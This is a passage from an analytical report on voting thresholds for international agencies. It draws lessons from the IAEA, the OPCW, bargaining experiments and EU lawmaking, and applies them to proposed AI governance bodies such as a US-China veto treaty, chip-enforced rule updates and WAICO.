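An agency's staff can harm a state without any vote, through their choices about which sites to inspect, how hard to press for access and how to word their findings. Bustani claimed that soon after his election one member state had tried to make him hand over a copy of every inspection report. A Director-General who gave in to such a demand would be helping one government spy on the others, and the members might never find out. Before the April vote, Bustani warned that his successor would become "a hostage" of the United States and its supporters. He was fighting for his job when he said this, but any later head of the agency would know that 48 governments had been enough to remove him.

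A high threshold for dismissal makes the staff more independent, whether they use that independence well or badly. A blocking minority could protect a biased director just as it could protect an honest one. Outside audits, published reasons for inspections and a right of appeal for the inspected state can all check conduct that a vote does not.

High thresholds also don't limit the power to decide which cases come to a vote, as the IAEA Board's lenient treatment of South Korea showed. A country with powerful friends may never face a vote, while one with powerful enemies may face the same accusation in several bodies until one of them adopts it.

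Governments can abuse the power to block as well. Hungary held up a loan to Ukraine to get its oil back, and the United States emptied the WTO's appeals court by refusing appointments. The higher the threshold, the fewer governments it takes to do this.

A powerful state that cannot win a vote may act alone. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* compares many countries and finds that sanctions can damage health about as much as armed conflict. The effects were particularly strong for economic sanctions, unilateral sanctions and American sanctions. An international agency's threshold cannot prevent unilateral sanctions, and a threshold so high that the agency rarely acts may give governments another reason to impose them.

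## Do high thresholds make organisations too slow?

Delay is easier to study than abuse because researchers can measure when a decision was made. They have run bargaining experiments, counted the decisions of international organisations and timed the passage of EU laws. Most of this work compares some kind of majority voting with unanimity or consensus. It provides less evidence about moving from a simple majority to two-thirds, the change that would have changed the results of the IAEA Board's recent votes on Iran.

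### Bargaining over money

Buchanan and Tullock expected members to bargain harder when each had a veto. Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, tested this on 48 Oxford students, who played in groups of three with £20 to divide. In each round every player proposed a division, all three voted on each proposal, and a computer picked one proposal to count. If that proposal had enough votes, the players took their shares; otherwise the money shrank by 10% and the group tried again. For half the students, a proposal needed two of the three votes to pass, and for the other half it needed all three.

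In the first round, 87% of proposals had enough votes under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. Some of that gap arises because a proposer needs two other people's votes under unanimity but only one under majority rule. Individual players were also more likely to reject low offers under unanimity. When offered about 30% of the money, roughly what they could expect in theory by waiting, they refused 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. For better offers, the rule made no difference.

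Miller and Vanberg think players refused offers less often under majority rule because they feared being left out. In the last ten games under that rule, more than three-quarters of proposals gave one player nothing, so a player who refused an offer might get nothing next time. Refusing was safer under unanimity because nobody could be left out, but it gained players little. In the 22 cases Miller and Vanberg could follow, players who had refused an average of 28% were offered an average of 32% in the next round. If both figures are shares of the money then on the table, the average offer rose from £5.60 to £5.76, and the delay left less money for the rest of the group.

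*Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) reports a second experiment, which put 101 students in groups of three or seven and halved the money after each failed round. The table gives the first-round results of both experiments. The last column estimates the average share of the money a group would lose to delay if later rounds went like the first.

| Group | Passed under majority rule | Passed under unanimity | Money lost to delay: majority / unanimity |
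|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, 10% lost per failed round | 87% | 70% | 1.5% / 4% |
| Three players, half lost per failed round | 88% | 74% | 6% / 15% |
| Seven players, half lost per failed round | 75% | 67% | 14% / 20% |

Unanimity led to more delay in every case, but Miller and Vanberg had expected the gap to widen in larger groups, and it did not. The estimate is also rough, because the second experiment had only eight sessions and the effect of unanimity was significant only at the 10% level once they allowed for similarities among players in the same session.

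These games have stricter procedures than real diplomacy, where people talk and can make an offer whenever they like. Tremewan and Vanberg loosened the procedure and still found more delay under unanimity. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, players could talk before anyone made a proposal, but every second of talk raised the chance that the game would end with a poor result for the group. They nevertheless talked for longer under unanimity.

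Quick agreement can also be a mistake. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, 2023) studies groups that might have more to divide if they waited. Suppose three members can divide 10 today or 12 tomorrow, and each expects 4 on average if they wait. Under majority rule, today's proposer can give one partner 4, keep 6 and leave the third member with nothing, so the group settles at once and forgoes the extra 2. Under unanimity, the proposer would have to give both of the others 4 and would keep only 2, so it prefers to wait.

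The experiment supported the prediction that majorities can settle too early, although majorities shared the money more equally than the theory implies. A board that condemned a state a month before its inspectors finished their report would make a similar mistake. So delay does less harm when members learn something useful in the meantime.

### From seven students to 35 governments

In the seven-player groups, a proposal needed the consent of six people besides the proposer, and 67% passed. If the six decided independently, each must have accepted about 93.5% of proposals. The next table applies that acceptance rate, and two lower ones, to a board of 35, assuming that the sponsor votes yes and the other 34 members decide independently.

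| Chance that each other member votes yes | Passes if 18 votes are needed | Passes if 24 are needed | Passes if all 35 are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 91% | 23% | Almost never |
| 80% | Almost always | 97% | 0.05% |
| 93.5% | Almost always | Almost always | 10% |

On a large board, a unanimity rule stops most proposals even when nearly every member supports them. A two-thirds rule blocks few proposals when support is strong, but many when support is around 60%. Support on the IAEA Board has been near that level in votes on Iran since 2024, with between 19 and 23 of the 35 members voting yes.

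Governments do not decide independently, and sponsors rewrite their texts to win votes. Even so, the table is a reason not to treat the laboratory results as evidence about supermajorities in general, because a two-thirds rule may cause almost no delay in one dispute and block action altogether in another.

### Counting decisions and timing laws

Political scientists have used the records of 30 international organisations from 1980 to 2011 to look for effects of voting rules. They counted the decisions each organisation's main body adopted every year and measured each total against that body's average in earlier years. This let them compare the EU, which adopted hundreds of decisions a year, with the International Whaling Commission, which adopted about a dozen.

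Output grew faster in the long run where members had moved towards majority voting. For example, after the Lisbon Treaty extended majority voting in the EU, the EU Council adopted about 120 more decisions in 2011 than in 2010, a slightly smaller rise than the statistical model predicted. The short-run results were mixed. In bodies that had relied on consensus, a first step towards majority voting was associated with lower output in the short run. The long-run effect was not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis, including one that did not adjust for events affecting all the organisations in the same year.

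A count of decisions is a crude measure, because it weights trivial and important decisions equally. It can also rise for reasons unrelated to voting. *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union* (Schulz and König, 2000) reports that the number of legal acts adopted each year rose from under 300 in the mid-1970s to over 500 in the mid-1980s. For most of that time, ministers still waited for one another's agreement under the Luxembourg Compromise.

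The time between a proposal and its adoption is a better measure of speed. Schulz and König and several later researchers timed EU laws this way, using quite different samples and statistical methods. They all found that laws pass faster when ministers can decide by qualified majority, even though ministers seldom outvote anyone. They also found that laws pass more slowly under "co-decision", which gives the European Parliament the same power over a law as the EU Council. *Ever-growing towards ever-slower Union*, which uses figures from 1984 to 1996, also concludes that the voting rule affects how quickly laws pass.

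Governments have often made both changes at once, so the two effects work against each other. As *The Efficiency of Legislative Decision-Making in the Council of the EU* explains, the Lisbon Treaty extended majority voting to make the EU more efficient and extended co-decision to make it more democratic. In Tsebelis's terms, the treaty took vetoes away from individual governments and gave one to the Parliament. A drafter who lowers the voting threshold on an agency's board but also requires a second body's consent may not speed up decisions.

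### How insiders and experts see it

Forethought summarises a 2022 survey by Panke, Polat and Hohlstein, in which about 1,000 delegates to some 50 organisations rated their own organisation. Organisations that decided by consensus got lower marks for solving problems. Marks were higher where the secretariat was independent and where diplomats habitually reasoned with one another, so delegates do not seem to have minded long discussion. However, the survey measures impressions, and delegates who work on an intractable subject might give their organisation low marks whatever its voting rule.

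A more recent survey avoids that problem by using invented organisations. For *The Effect of Institutional Design on IOs’ Ability to Deal with Challenges*, Verhaegen, Dijkstra and Sommerer showed 763 experts pairs of these organisations in August and September 2025, systematically varying their features. The experts judged which of each pair would be more likely to survive and do its job if it faced gridlock, withdrawals by members or a shortage of money. They thought independent initiatives by an organisation's leaders would do most to break gridlock.

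The record of the 30 organisations gives this only limited support. Among them, greater authority for independent bodies was generally associated with lower output, except where outside groups such as charities and businesses had a great deal of access. Experts may be too optimistic about what leaders can do, or the two findings may be about different things, since a director who breaks one deadlock will hardly change the number of decisions members adopt in a year.

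### Do hard subjects attract strict rules?

A body that decides by unanimity may be slow because of that rule, or because its members disagree deeply about its subject and insisted on a veto for that reason. In the second case, lowering the threshold would speed up decisions less than a comparison with faster bodies suggests.

There is good evidence that governments choose rules in this way. In *Balancing design objectives*, Blake and Payton (2015) examined the founding rules of 266 organisations. Other things being equal, security organisations were 48 percentage points more likely to use unanimity, and economic organisations other than banks and commodity bodies were 36 points more likely. Simple comparisons will therefore tend to attribute some of the delay caused by an organisation's subject matter to unanimity.

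Size creates a bias in the other direction. Blake and Payton estimate that an organisation with five founding members had about a 50% chance of adopting unanimity, one with 15 about 25%, and one with more than 40 almost none. If small groups agree more easily, as they did in the laboratory, then unanimity has mostly been used where agreement is easier. The statistics could therefore show little harm from unanimity even if it would be disastrous in a body of 190 states.

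The experiments avoid both biases because the students did not choose their rule. The study of 30 organisations avoids part of the problem by comparing each organisation with its own past, but members may relax a voting rule when they have begun to agree more. In the EU's freeze on Russian assets, the same governments decided the same subject under two rules, but this is one case, and every renewal under the old rule had passed.

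Since these methods have different weaknesses and mostly point the same way, unanimity probably does cause delay, though how much it delays governments is far less certain. *Beyond institutional design* argues that an organisation performs well when it can set policy free of individual states' interests, and that formal rules cannot guarantee this freedom. The freedom depends more on how technical the organisation's work is and on its alliances above and below the level of the state. The evidence comes from governments' evaluations of organisations, a survey of the organisations' staff and case studies of food security. If the argument is right, two agencies with the same charter could differ a good deal in speed.

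### Why some organisations react faster in a crisis

For *Time to react* (2014), Heidi Hardt interviewed decision-makers at the African Union, the EU, the Organization of American States and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe to learn why some organisations answer calls for intervention faster than others. Global Observatory's *New Book Suggests Rigid Norms Delay Crisis Response Times* (2014) gives Rwanda, South Sudan and the Central African Republic as examples of conflicts in which speed could save lives.

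Hardt's explanation is institutional culture, meaning the informal norms and personal relations among the people who decide. This makes sense for bodies that need broad agreement, because ambassadors who know and trust one another can find out before a meeting who will object and what would satisfy them. The evidence comes from four organisations, and diplomats may overrate the importance of their own friendships. But if Hardt is right, a new agency would be slowest in its first years, before its delegates knew one another.

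*Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* separates the time an organisation takes to recognise a crisis, decide on measures and carry them out, using the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa as its example. A voting rule mainly affects the time taken to decide.

The IAEA took 44 months to reach a conclusion about Syria's suspected reactor, then 16 days to act on it. The OPCW took three years to name the culprit in the March 2017 chemical attacks in Syria, then three months to act. A lower voting threshold could have saved at most 16 days in the first case and three months in the second. By contrast, most of the delay over Iran between 2003 and 2005 came from bargaining over how to respond.

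Maastricht University's *Ad hoc crisis responses* says that decisions requiring consensus or unanimity often take weeks or months, and that governments form temporary coalitions because these act much faster. Coalitions are faster partly because they include only governments that already want the same thing. An organisation that admitted only like-minded states might also be fast under unanimity.

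In March 2011, a coalition led by France, the United Kingdom and the United States began bombing Libyan government forces. Within days, its members and Turkey were arguing over whether NATO should control the operation. Blake and Payton recount that Turkey wanted NATO in charge, partly to restrain France, and used NATO's consensus rule to block the alliance's planning when France resisted. The veto delayed NATO but did not prevent the bombing, because the coalition had not needed NATO's permission to start.

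### Delays measured against AI progress

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Task length here means the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which largely involve software. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) over a delay of *t* months. The table applies this formula to delays at existing organisations.

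| Delay | Length | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Council's time limit for stopping a challenge inspection | 12 hours | 0.3% |
| IAEA Board's attempt at consensus on North Korea | 5 weeks | 25% |
| Hungary's block on the loan to Ukraine | 2 months | 47% |
| OPCW's investigation report to the OPCW Council's decision on Syria | 3 months | 78% |
| OPCW's investigation report to Syria's suspension | 12 months | 10 times |
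| IAEA Board's finding against Iran to the report to the Security Council | 15 months | 18 times |

The 15-month delay covers about four doublings in the length of task that AI models can manage. METR found that public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours in November 2026. If the trend continued for 15 months, they would reach nearly 500 hours, or about 12 working weeks. An agency that began that November to draft safety rules for models able to do a 40-hour task, a full working week, would have about two months before public models passed that mark. A dispute as long as the one over Ukraine's loan would use up all of that time.

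The trend may not last, and a model that can complete longer tasks is not necessarily more dangerous. METR's tasks also mostly test software skills, and its figures are for tasks that models complete half the time. The figures are most useful as a measure of how quickly members' information goes out of date. An assessment could be sound when inspectors wrote it, but by the time a board voted on it, newer models could be much more capable than the one it described. METR also warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure, which suggests that an AI agency might be slow to recognise a problem, as the IAEA was in Syria, even before any delay in voting.

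Not every decision has to keep up with this pace. The following division is a judgement about what each kind of delay would cost.

| Time available | Decisions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Ordering a developer to keep its records; sending inspectors to a suspected site; pausing a training run or release after a serious warning | Evidence can disappear in minutes, and some harm cannot be undone |
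| Weeks | Finding a violation; imposing a penalty; extending or lifting a pause; updating a technical limit | Members need time to examine evidence, but it soon goes out of date |
| Months or longer | Passing a budget; choosing the agency's head; admitting members; amending the charter | Little is lost if the old arrangements continue in the meantime |

The size of the required majority matters little for decisions that cannot wait more than a few hours. The IAEA Board normally gives 72 hours' notice of a meeting, and delegates need instructions from their capitals before they vote, so even a simple majority would come too late. Either someone must have the power to act before the members vote, or the measure must take effect unless the members stop it, as a challenge inspection does.

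The threshold matters most for decisions that can take weeks. Most of them could wait five weeks for consensus, but not a year. A two-thirds rule might add no time when the evidence is clear and support is broad, but might block a decision indefinitely when support is near 60%. For such decisions, the time an agency takes would depend less on the fraction than on how many governments were undecided and whether anyone could make them vote by a deadline.

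Decisions on budgets and appointments can wait only if the charter keeps the old budget and the old head in place until members agree on new ones. Some technical limits may also be too hard to change. If drafters write a limit on computing power into the charter itself, changing it requires an amendment, which takes years. By then, developers may have found ways to train dangerous models with far less computing power.

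Speed also matters to those an agency restricts. A company wrongly paused for 15 months would resume about four doublings behind its rivals, so the table allows the same few weeks for lifting a pause as for extending one.

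## What voting rules have been proposed for an AI agency?

Researchers and campaigners have proposed several AI agencies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists treaty plans from the campaign group PauseAI, from Tolga Bilge, and from Miotti and Wasil, each with its own international body. Voting rules differ a good deal among the proposals that spell them out in detail. One would give the United States and China a veto each, another would build the voting rule into AI chips, and a third would tie votes to investment.

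### Two governments with a veto each

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) as a threat to human survival. Their treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, slightly less than some near-frontier models took in mid-2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need permission.

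An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. New decisions would need consensus, so if the two disagreed, nothing would change. A technical body under a Director-General would do the daily work, but either government could veto its decisions. Other countries could join the agreement and might attend some debates, but would have no vote.

Scher and colleagues leave open which other states might later join the Council. They argue that the agreement will adapt faster if few parties have to approve changes. If every member had to approve a proposal, and each independently approved sound proposals 90% of the time, two members would pass 81% of sound proposals, five would pass 59%, and ten would pass only 35%.

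A veto protects whatever happens when the two governments disagree, and in this treaty that varies from one decision to the next:

| Decision | Who must agree | If one of the two governments refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Inspectors from both countries | No training |
| Pausing such a run | The technical body, subject to veto | Training can resume |
| Keeping an emergency limit after 30 days | Both governments | The old limit returns |
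| Raising a limit | Both governments | The limit stays |
| Inspecting a suspected site | Both governments | Inspectors stay out |
| Finding a violation | Both governments | The accused state keeps its good standing |
| Amending the treaty | Both governments | The text stays as it is |

The veto favours caution in the first row, since either country can stop the other's companies from starting a large training run. In the second row it can work against caution, because a government could overrule a pause on its own company.

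If tests showed that models trained with 6 × 10^23 operations were already dangerous, and waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General could lower the limit to 3 × 10^23 the same day. The Director-General could use the same power to tighten the limit on the size of chip clusters exempt from monitoring and the boundaries of banned research. A new limit would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

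It is unclear from the text whether a government could veto the emergency limit before the 30 days ended, or whether the Director-General could issue the same order again on day 31. The technical body's ordinary changes seem to stand unless a member vetoes them, whereas an emergency change ends unless both members approve it. Oddly, a government could therefore end an emergency change, but not an ordinary one, by doing nothing.

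Both governments would apparently have to agree to dismiss the Director-General, so neither could do so alone over an unwelcome order. But they would also have to agree on any appointment, so after a four-year term either government could refuse to reappoint the Director-General or leave the post empty, as the United States did with the WTO's appeals judges.

Blocking a tighter limit does not fully preserve the status quo, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall threefold each year. On that trend, a training run at the 10^24 limit a year from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes 3 × 10^24 operations today. The treaty would ban most of the research behind the trend, so the operations needed should fall more slowly than that.

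Either government could keep the limit in force indefinitely, even if researchers later showed that it was far stricter than safety required. The Director-General could authorise exceptions for activities such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, even above 10^24 operations, but these would also be subject to veto.

Scher and colleagues see this difficulty as an advantage because it resists short-term pressure to relax the rules. That is reasonable if the danger is as serious as they believe, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. However, a government might also refuse to raise the limit because doing so would help its rival's companies more than its own. Countries without a vote would have to accept the result or leave, which requires 12 months' notice and giving up or disabling their large chip clusters.

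Suppose American intelligence points to a hidden data centre in China, and the United States asks for a challenge inspection. The Council must approve the request by consensus, and the text does not stop China, as a Council member, from voting on its own case. The United States could block a Chinese request in the same way, but a country outside the Council could not block a request to inspect it.

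Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but made them stricter in one respect by requiring the inspected state to open the site within 24 hours. They left out the Convention's rules that an inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it and that the accused state cannot vote.

In a council of two, excluding the accused state from the vote would let the accuser decide alone. The treaty caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country. A better solution might be to give each Council member the right to order some of these, say five a year, in the other's territory without its consent.

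The veto would matter less at declared sites, which both countries' inspectors could watch all the time. Each government would also keep its own intelligence service, and a refusal to admit inspectors would be suspicious. But a government that is refused has a drastic alternative, because the treaty lets any member state with "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes.

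These actions are meant as a last resort, to be taken only after sanctions or other pressure, except in emergencies. The Council reviews them afterwards, though a Council member that had acted could presumably block a finding against itself. One government could therefore bomb a building on its own, while sending inspectors into it would take two. If the accused could not veto an inspection, the other side could check its evidence peacefully before attacking.

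### A voting rule inside the chip

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers a technology that could enforce some decisions automatically. A tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip would check that the chip's work followed an agreed set of rules. To change the rules, governments would sign an update with secret digital keys, and the processor would apply the voting rule built into it by rejecting any update without the right signatures.

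In the basic version, every state or group of states on a short list of "approvers" must sign, so each has a veto. This makes it hard for one group to write rules that serve its own politics. But it also lets the approver most willing to take risks decide how cautious the whole system is, and each additional approver slows the system down.

The alternative is a supermajority, in which an update needs *k* of *n* votes and larger states may hold more votes. Aarne and Petrie do not settle on values for *k* and *n*. They say a state needs *n* − *k* votes to block a rule, but it would actually need *n* − *k* + 1.

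A major state without enough votes to block decisions would run a serious risk, because the others could slow down a type of chip or model that it mainly used, out of political hostility or to make it share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto in practice, whatever the formal rule. They also give a counterargument, that a supermajority could restrain a state that was becoming too powerful. Governments might agree to this if they were unsure which of them that state would be. Buchanan and Tullock's model relies on similar uncertainty, but AI has less of it because everyone can see which countries lead.

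Enforcing rules through chips would also weaken Maggi and Morelli's argument for unanimity, which depends on outvoted members being free to ignore the result. A government could not easily ignore a rule that its own chips enforced. Supermajority voting would therefore be more workable, but losing a vote would have worse consequences, so governments would have more reason to demand a veto.

Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, to make users install the latest version. If governments had not agreed on a new set by then, the chips would lock. One approver could exploit this by refusing to sign until the others gave it what it wanted. An approver that had secretly bypassed the restrictions on its own chips might even want everyone else's to lock.

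Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the current rules. With three approvers, the system would work like this:

| Approvers willing to sign | Result |
|---|---|
| All three sign the update | New rules |
| Two sign an extension | The old rules continue |
| One or none | The chips lock |

Any approver could block a change, and none could shut the system down alone, but two could still threaten the third with a shutdown. Letting a single approver extend the rules would remove that threat, but it would also let a government cheat by publicly accepting stricter rules, then secretly extending the old ones in its own data centres.

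Another remedy is to let expired chips fall back to a permanent set of basic rules that allow small computations, so that a failed vote would do less damage. States would then need a veto less, although major states would probably still refuse to give up advanced AI research for long. The fallback would be hard to build into early versions of the technology.

Drafters could also use a "ratchet", which lets rules become looser but never stricter. This would suit governments that had imposed very tight rules after an accident and expected to relax them as they learned more. It would be a poor choice for governments that started with loose rules, because they could not tighten them in response to new evidence of danger.

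### Votes in proportion to investment

A plan for a joint international project to build advanced AI, modelled on Intelsat, would give members votes according to their equity. The United States would hold 52%. Eight other founders (Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom) would share 15%. The plan would reserve another 10% for countries that followed the project's rules, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%.

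Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing it for anyone to copy, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders. The United States could block these decisions, because the other members' votes fall short of two-thirds. Any four founders could also block them, because six must agree.

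Companies could buy shares but could not vote, so the outcome also depends on whether the two-thirds is measured against all shares or only voting shares. If companies bought all of the 23% and the count left out their shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. It would then pass the two-thirds test alone, and only the founders' test would restrain it.

Forethought tentatively considers weighted voting feasible among Western allies, since most of the opposition to it has come from developing countries. Weighted voting has also been used in a technology project whose members include rivals. ITER, which is developing nuclear fusion, includes the United States, China, Russia and India, and gives the EU about 45% of the votes and the other members about 10% each. But ITER requires unanimity on many issues, so its members risk less by accepting unequal votes.

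China would have less reason to accept an American majority. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. An AI project in which the United States held 52% of the votes would invite the same objection.

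### What governments have said and signed

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, the news agency AP reported. The United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to a Russian expert on the panel. Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

The panel assesses the effects and risks of AI and has no regulatory power. But the American delegate called it "a significant overreach" by the UN and said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. A body that could limit training or inspect data centres would presumably meet much stronger resistance.

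The outcome also depended on how votes were counted. Only 121 of the 193 members voted or abstained, so under a rule requiring two-thirds of all members, or 129 votes, the panel would have fallen 12 votes short even though almost no member opposed it.

According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future and its annex on digital cooperation without a vote in September 2024, after Russia, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria had tried to stop it at the last minute. In both cases the majority could go ahead because it needed very little from the states that disagreed.

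On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the China-backed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July. WAICO's listed functions include coordinating civilian AI policy, aligning technical standards and helping members build up their own AI, but not inspections.

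Its voting rule resembles that of the OPCW's Conference. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that two-thirds of the members must attend, and they must exhaust every effort to reach consensus before they can decide by two-thirds of those present and voting. With 29 members, 20 would have to attend. If all 20 voted, a proposal would need 14 votes, one more than Magliveras calculates. Each abstention could lower the number needed.

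The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras points out that two members could then hold a meeting, and one member's yes vote could carry a decision if the other abstained. This problem would disappear as more states ratified.

China has no veto in WAICO, despite the prediction that major states will insist on one. Governments can more easily accept being outvoted when little is at stake for them, and WAICO has no obvious way to restrict Chinese developers. China also led the project and hosts the organisation.

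The number of voters is also disputed. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). By that standard, a council of the United States and China would be far too small.

### Should the leading AI states have a veto?

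The argument for a veto is that the United States and China probably will not join without one. If either stayed out, some of the most capable developers could carry on as before while the agency made rules for everyone else. Scher and colleagues think no agreement would be viable without both countries. The American statement about the UN panel supports this view. So does the experience of the seabed authority, because companies now seek mining permits from a government that never became a full member.

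The argument against a veto is that it would go to the states the agency most needs to restrain. A government under suspicion could keep inspectors out, block a finding against itself and protect its allies. Russia used its Security Council veto in much this way to end the investigation into chemical attacks in Syria.

The balance between these arguments depends on how likely a state is to stay out if it is refused a veto. Suppose having a leading AI state in the agency is worth 6 if it can veto inspections and 8 if it cannot. Refusing the veto is worthwhile only if the chance that the state still joins is above 6/8, or 75%. If inspections mattered more, and membership without a veto was worth 18, the chance would only need to be above 33%.

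The Chemical Weapons Convention is evidence that this chance is not negligible. The United States, Russia and China all joined it, even though none can veto a challenge inspection. But nobody has tested that commitment, and American law lets the president refuse such an inspection. A great power may also care more about its lead in AI than about its chemical plants.

A compromise would give each leading state a veto over new obligations but not over checks on obligations it had already accepted. A hostile majority could not then rewrite the rules over any one of these states' objections, and no state could use its veto to hide a violation. A government worried about its companies' secrets would also want strict limits on inspectors' access, and perhaps a cap on the number of inspections.

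### Matching the rule to the decision

The next table applies this compromise to an imagined 35-member board that includes the United States and China. The rules are a judgement based on the record of existing agencies. The exact numbers matter less than what happens when a vote fails.

| Decision | Rule | If the required votes are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing a training run or tightening a limit after a serious warning | The agency's head acts alone for 30 days; a simple majority of those voting can extend the measure once, by 60 days | The measure lapses |
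| Inspecting a suspected site | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the uninvolved members vote to stop it within 12 hours | The inspection takes place |
| Finding a violation | Two-thirds of those voting and at least 18 yes votes, without the accused state | The state keeps its good standing |
| Imposing or renewing a penalty | Two-thirds of all members except the accused state, every six months | No penalty, or the penalty ends |
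| Changing a lasting limit, including rules built into chips | Two-thirds of those voting, with neither the United States nor China against | The existing limit stays |
| Appointing the head or passing the budget | Two-thirds of those voting | The previous head and budget continue |
| Amending the charter | Two-thirds of all members, with neither the United States nor China against | The charter stays as it is |

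The emergency power uses the 30-day period from Scher and colleagues but lets a majority extend the measure, so that one government cannot end it by staying silent. The charter should also forbid the head from repeating an order without new evidence, since repeated orders could make a temporary measure permanent. If the agency paused a company by mistake, the pause would end after 90 days at the latest, without the company having to win a vote.

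The accuser and the accused would not vote on an inspection, leaving 33 members. Blocking it would take 25 votes, so any nine members could ensure it went ahead. The rule would therefore be a weak defence against spiteful requests, and this weakness is tolerable only if inspectors keep what they learn secret.

A finding of violation requires at least 18 yes votes, so a handful of states cannot decide it alone. Penalties need broader support, which their sponsors have to maintain, but a bloc of 12 friendly states could still protect a guilty government.

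Changing a lasting limit requires the same support whether the change makes it stricter or looser. A dangerous model can do irreversible harm, which is a reason to make tightening easier, but a leading AI state might not join if a majority could tighten its limits permanently. Once it had joined, its veto over loosening would also protect the limits it wanted its rival to keep. In the two countries where it would matter most, the agency could therefore keep a new limit in place against the government's wishes for only 90 days. If the danger lasted longer, the agency would have to persuade that government before the 90 days ended.
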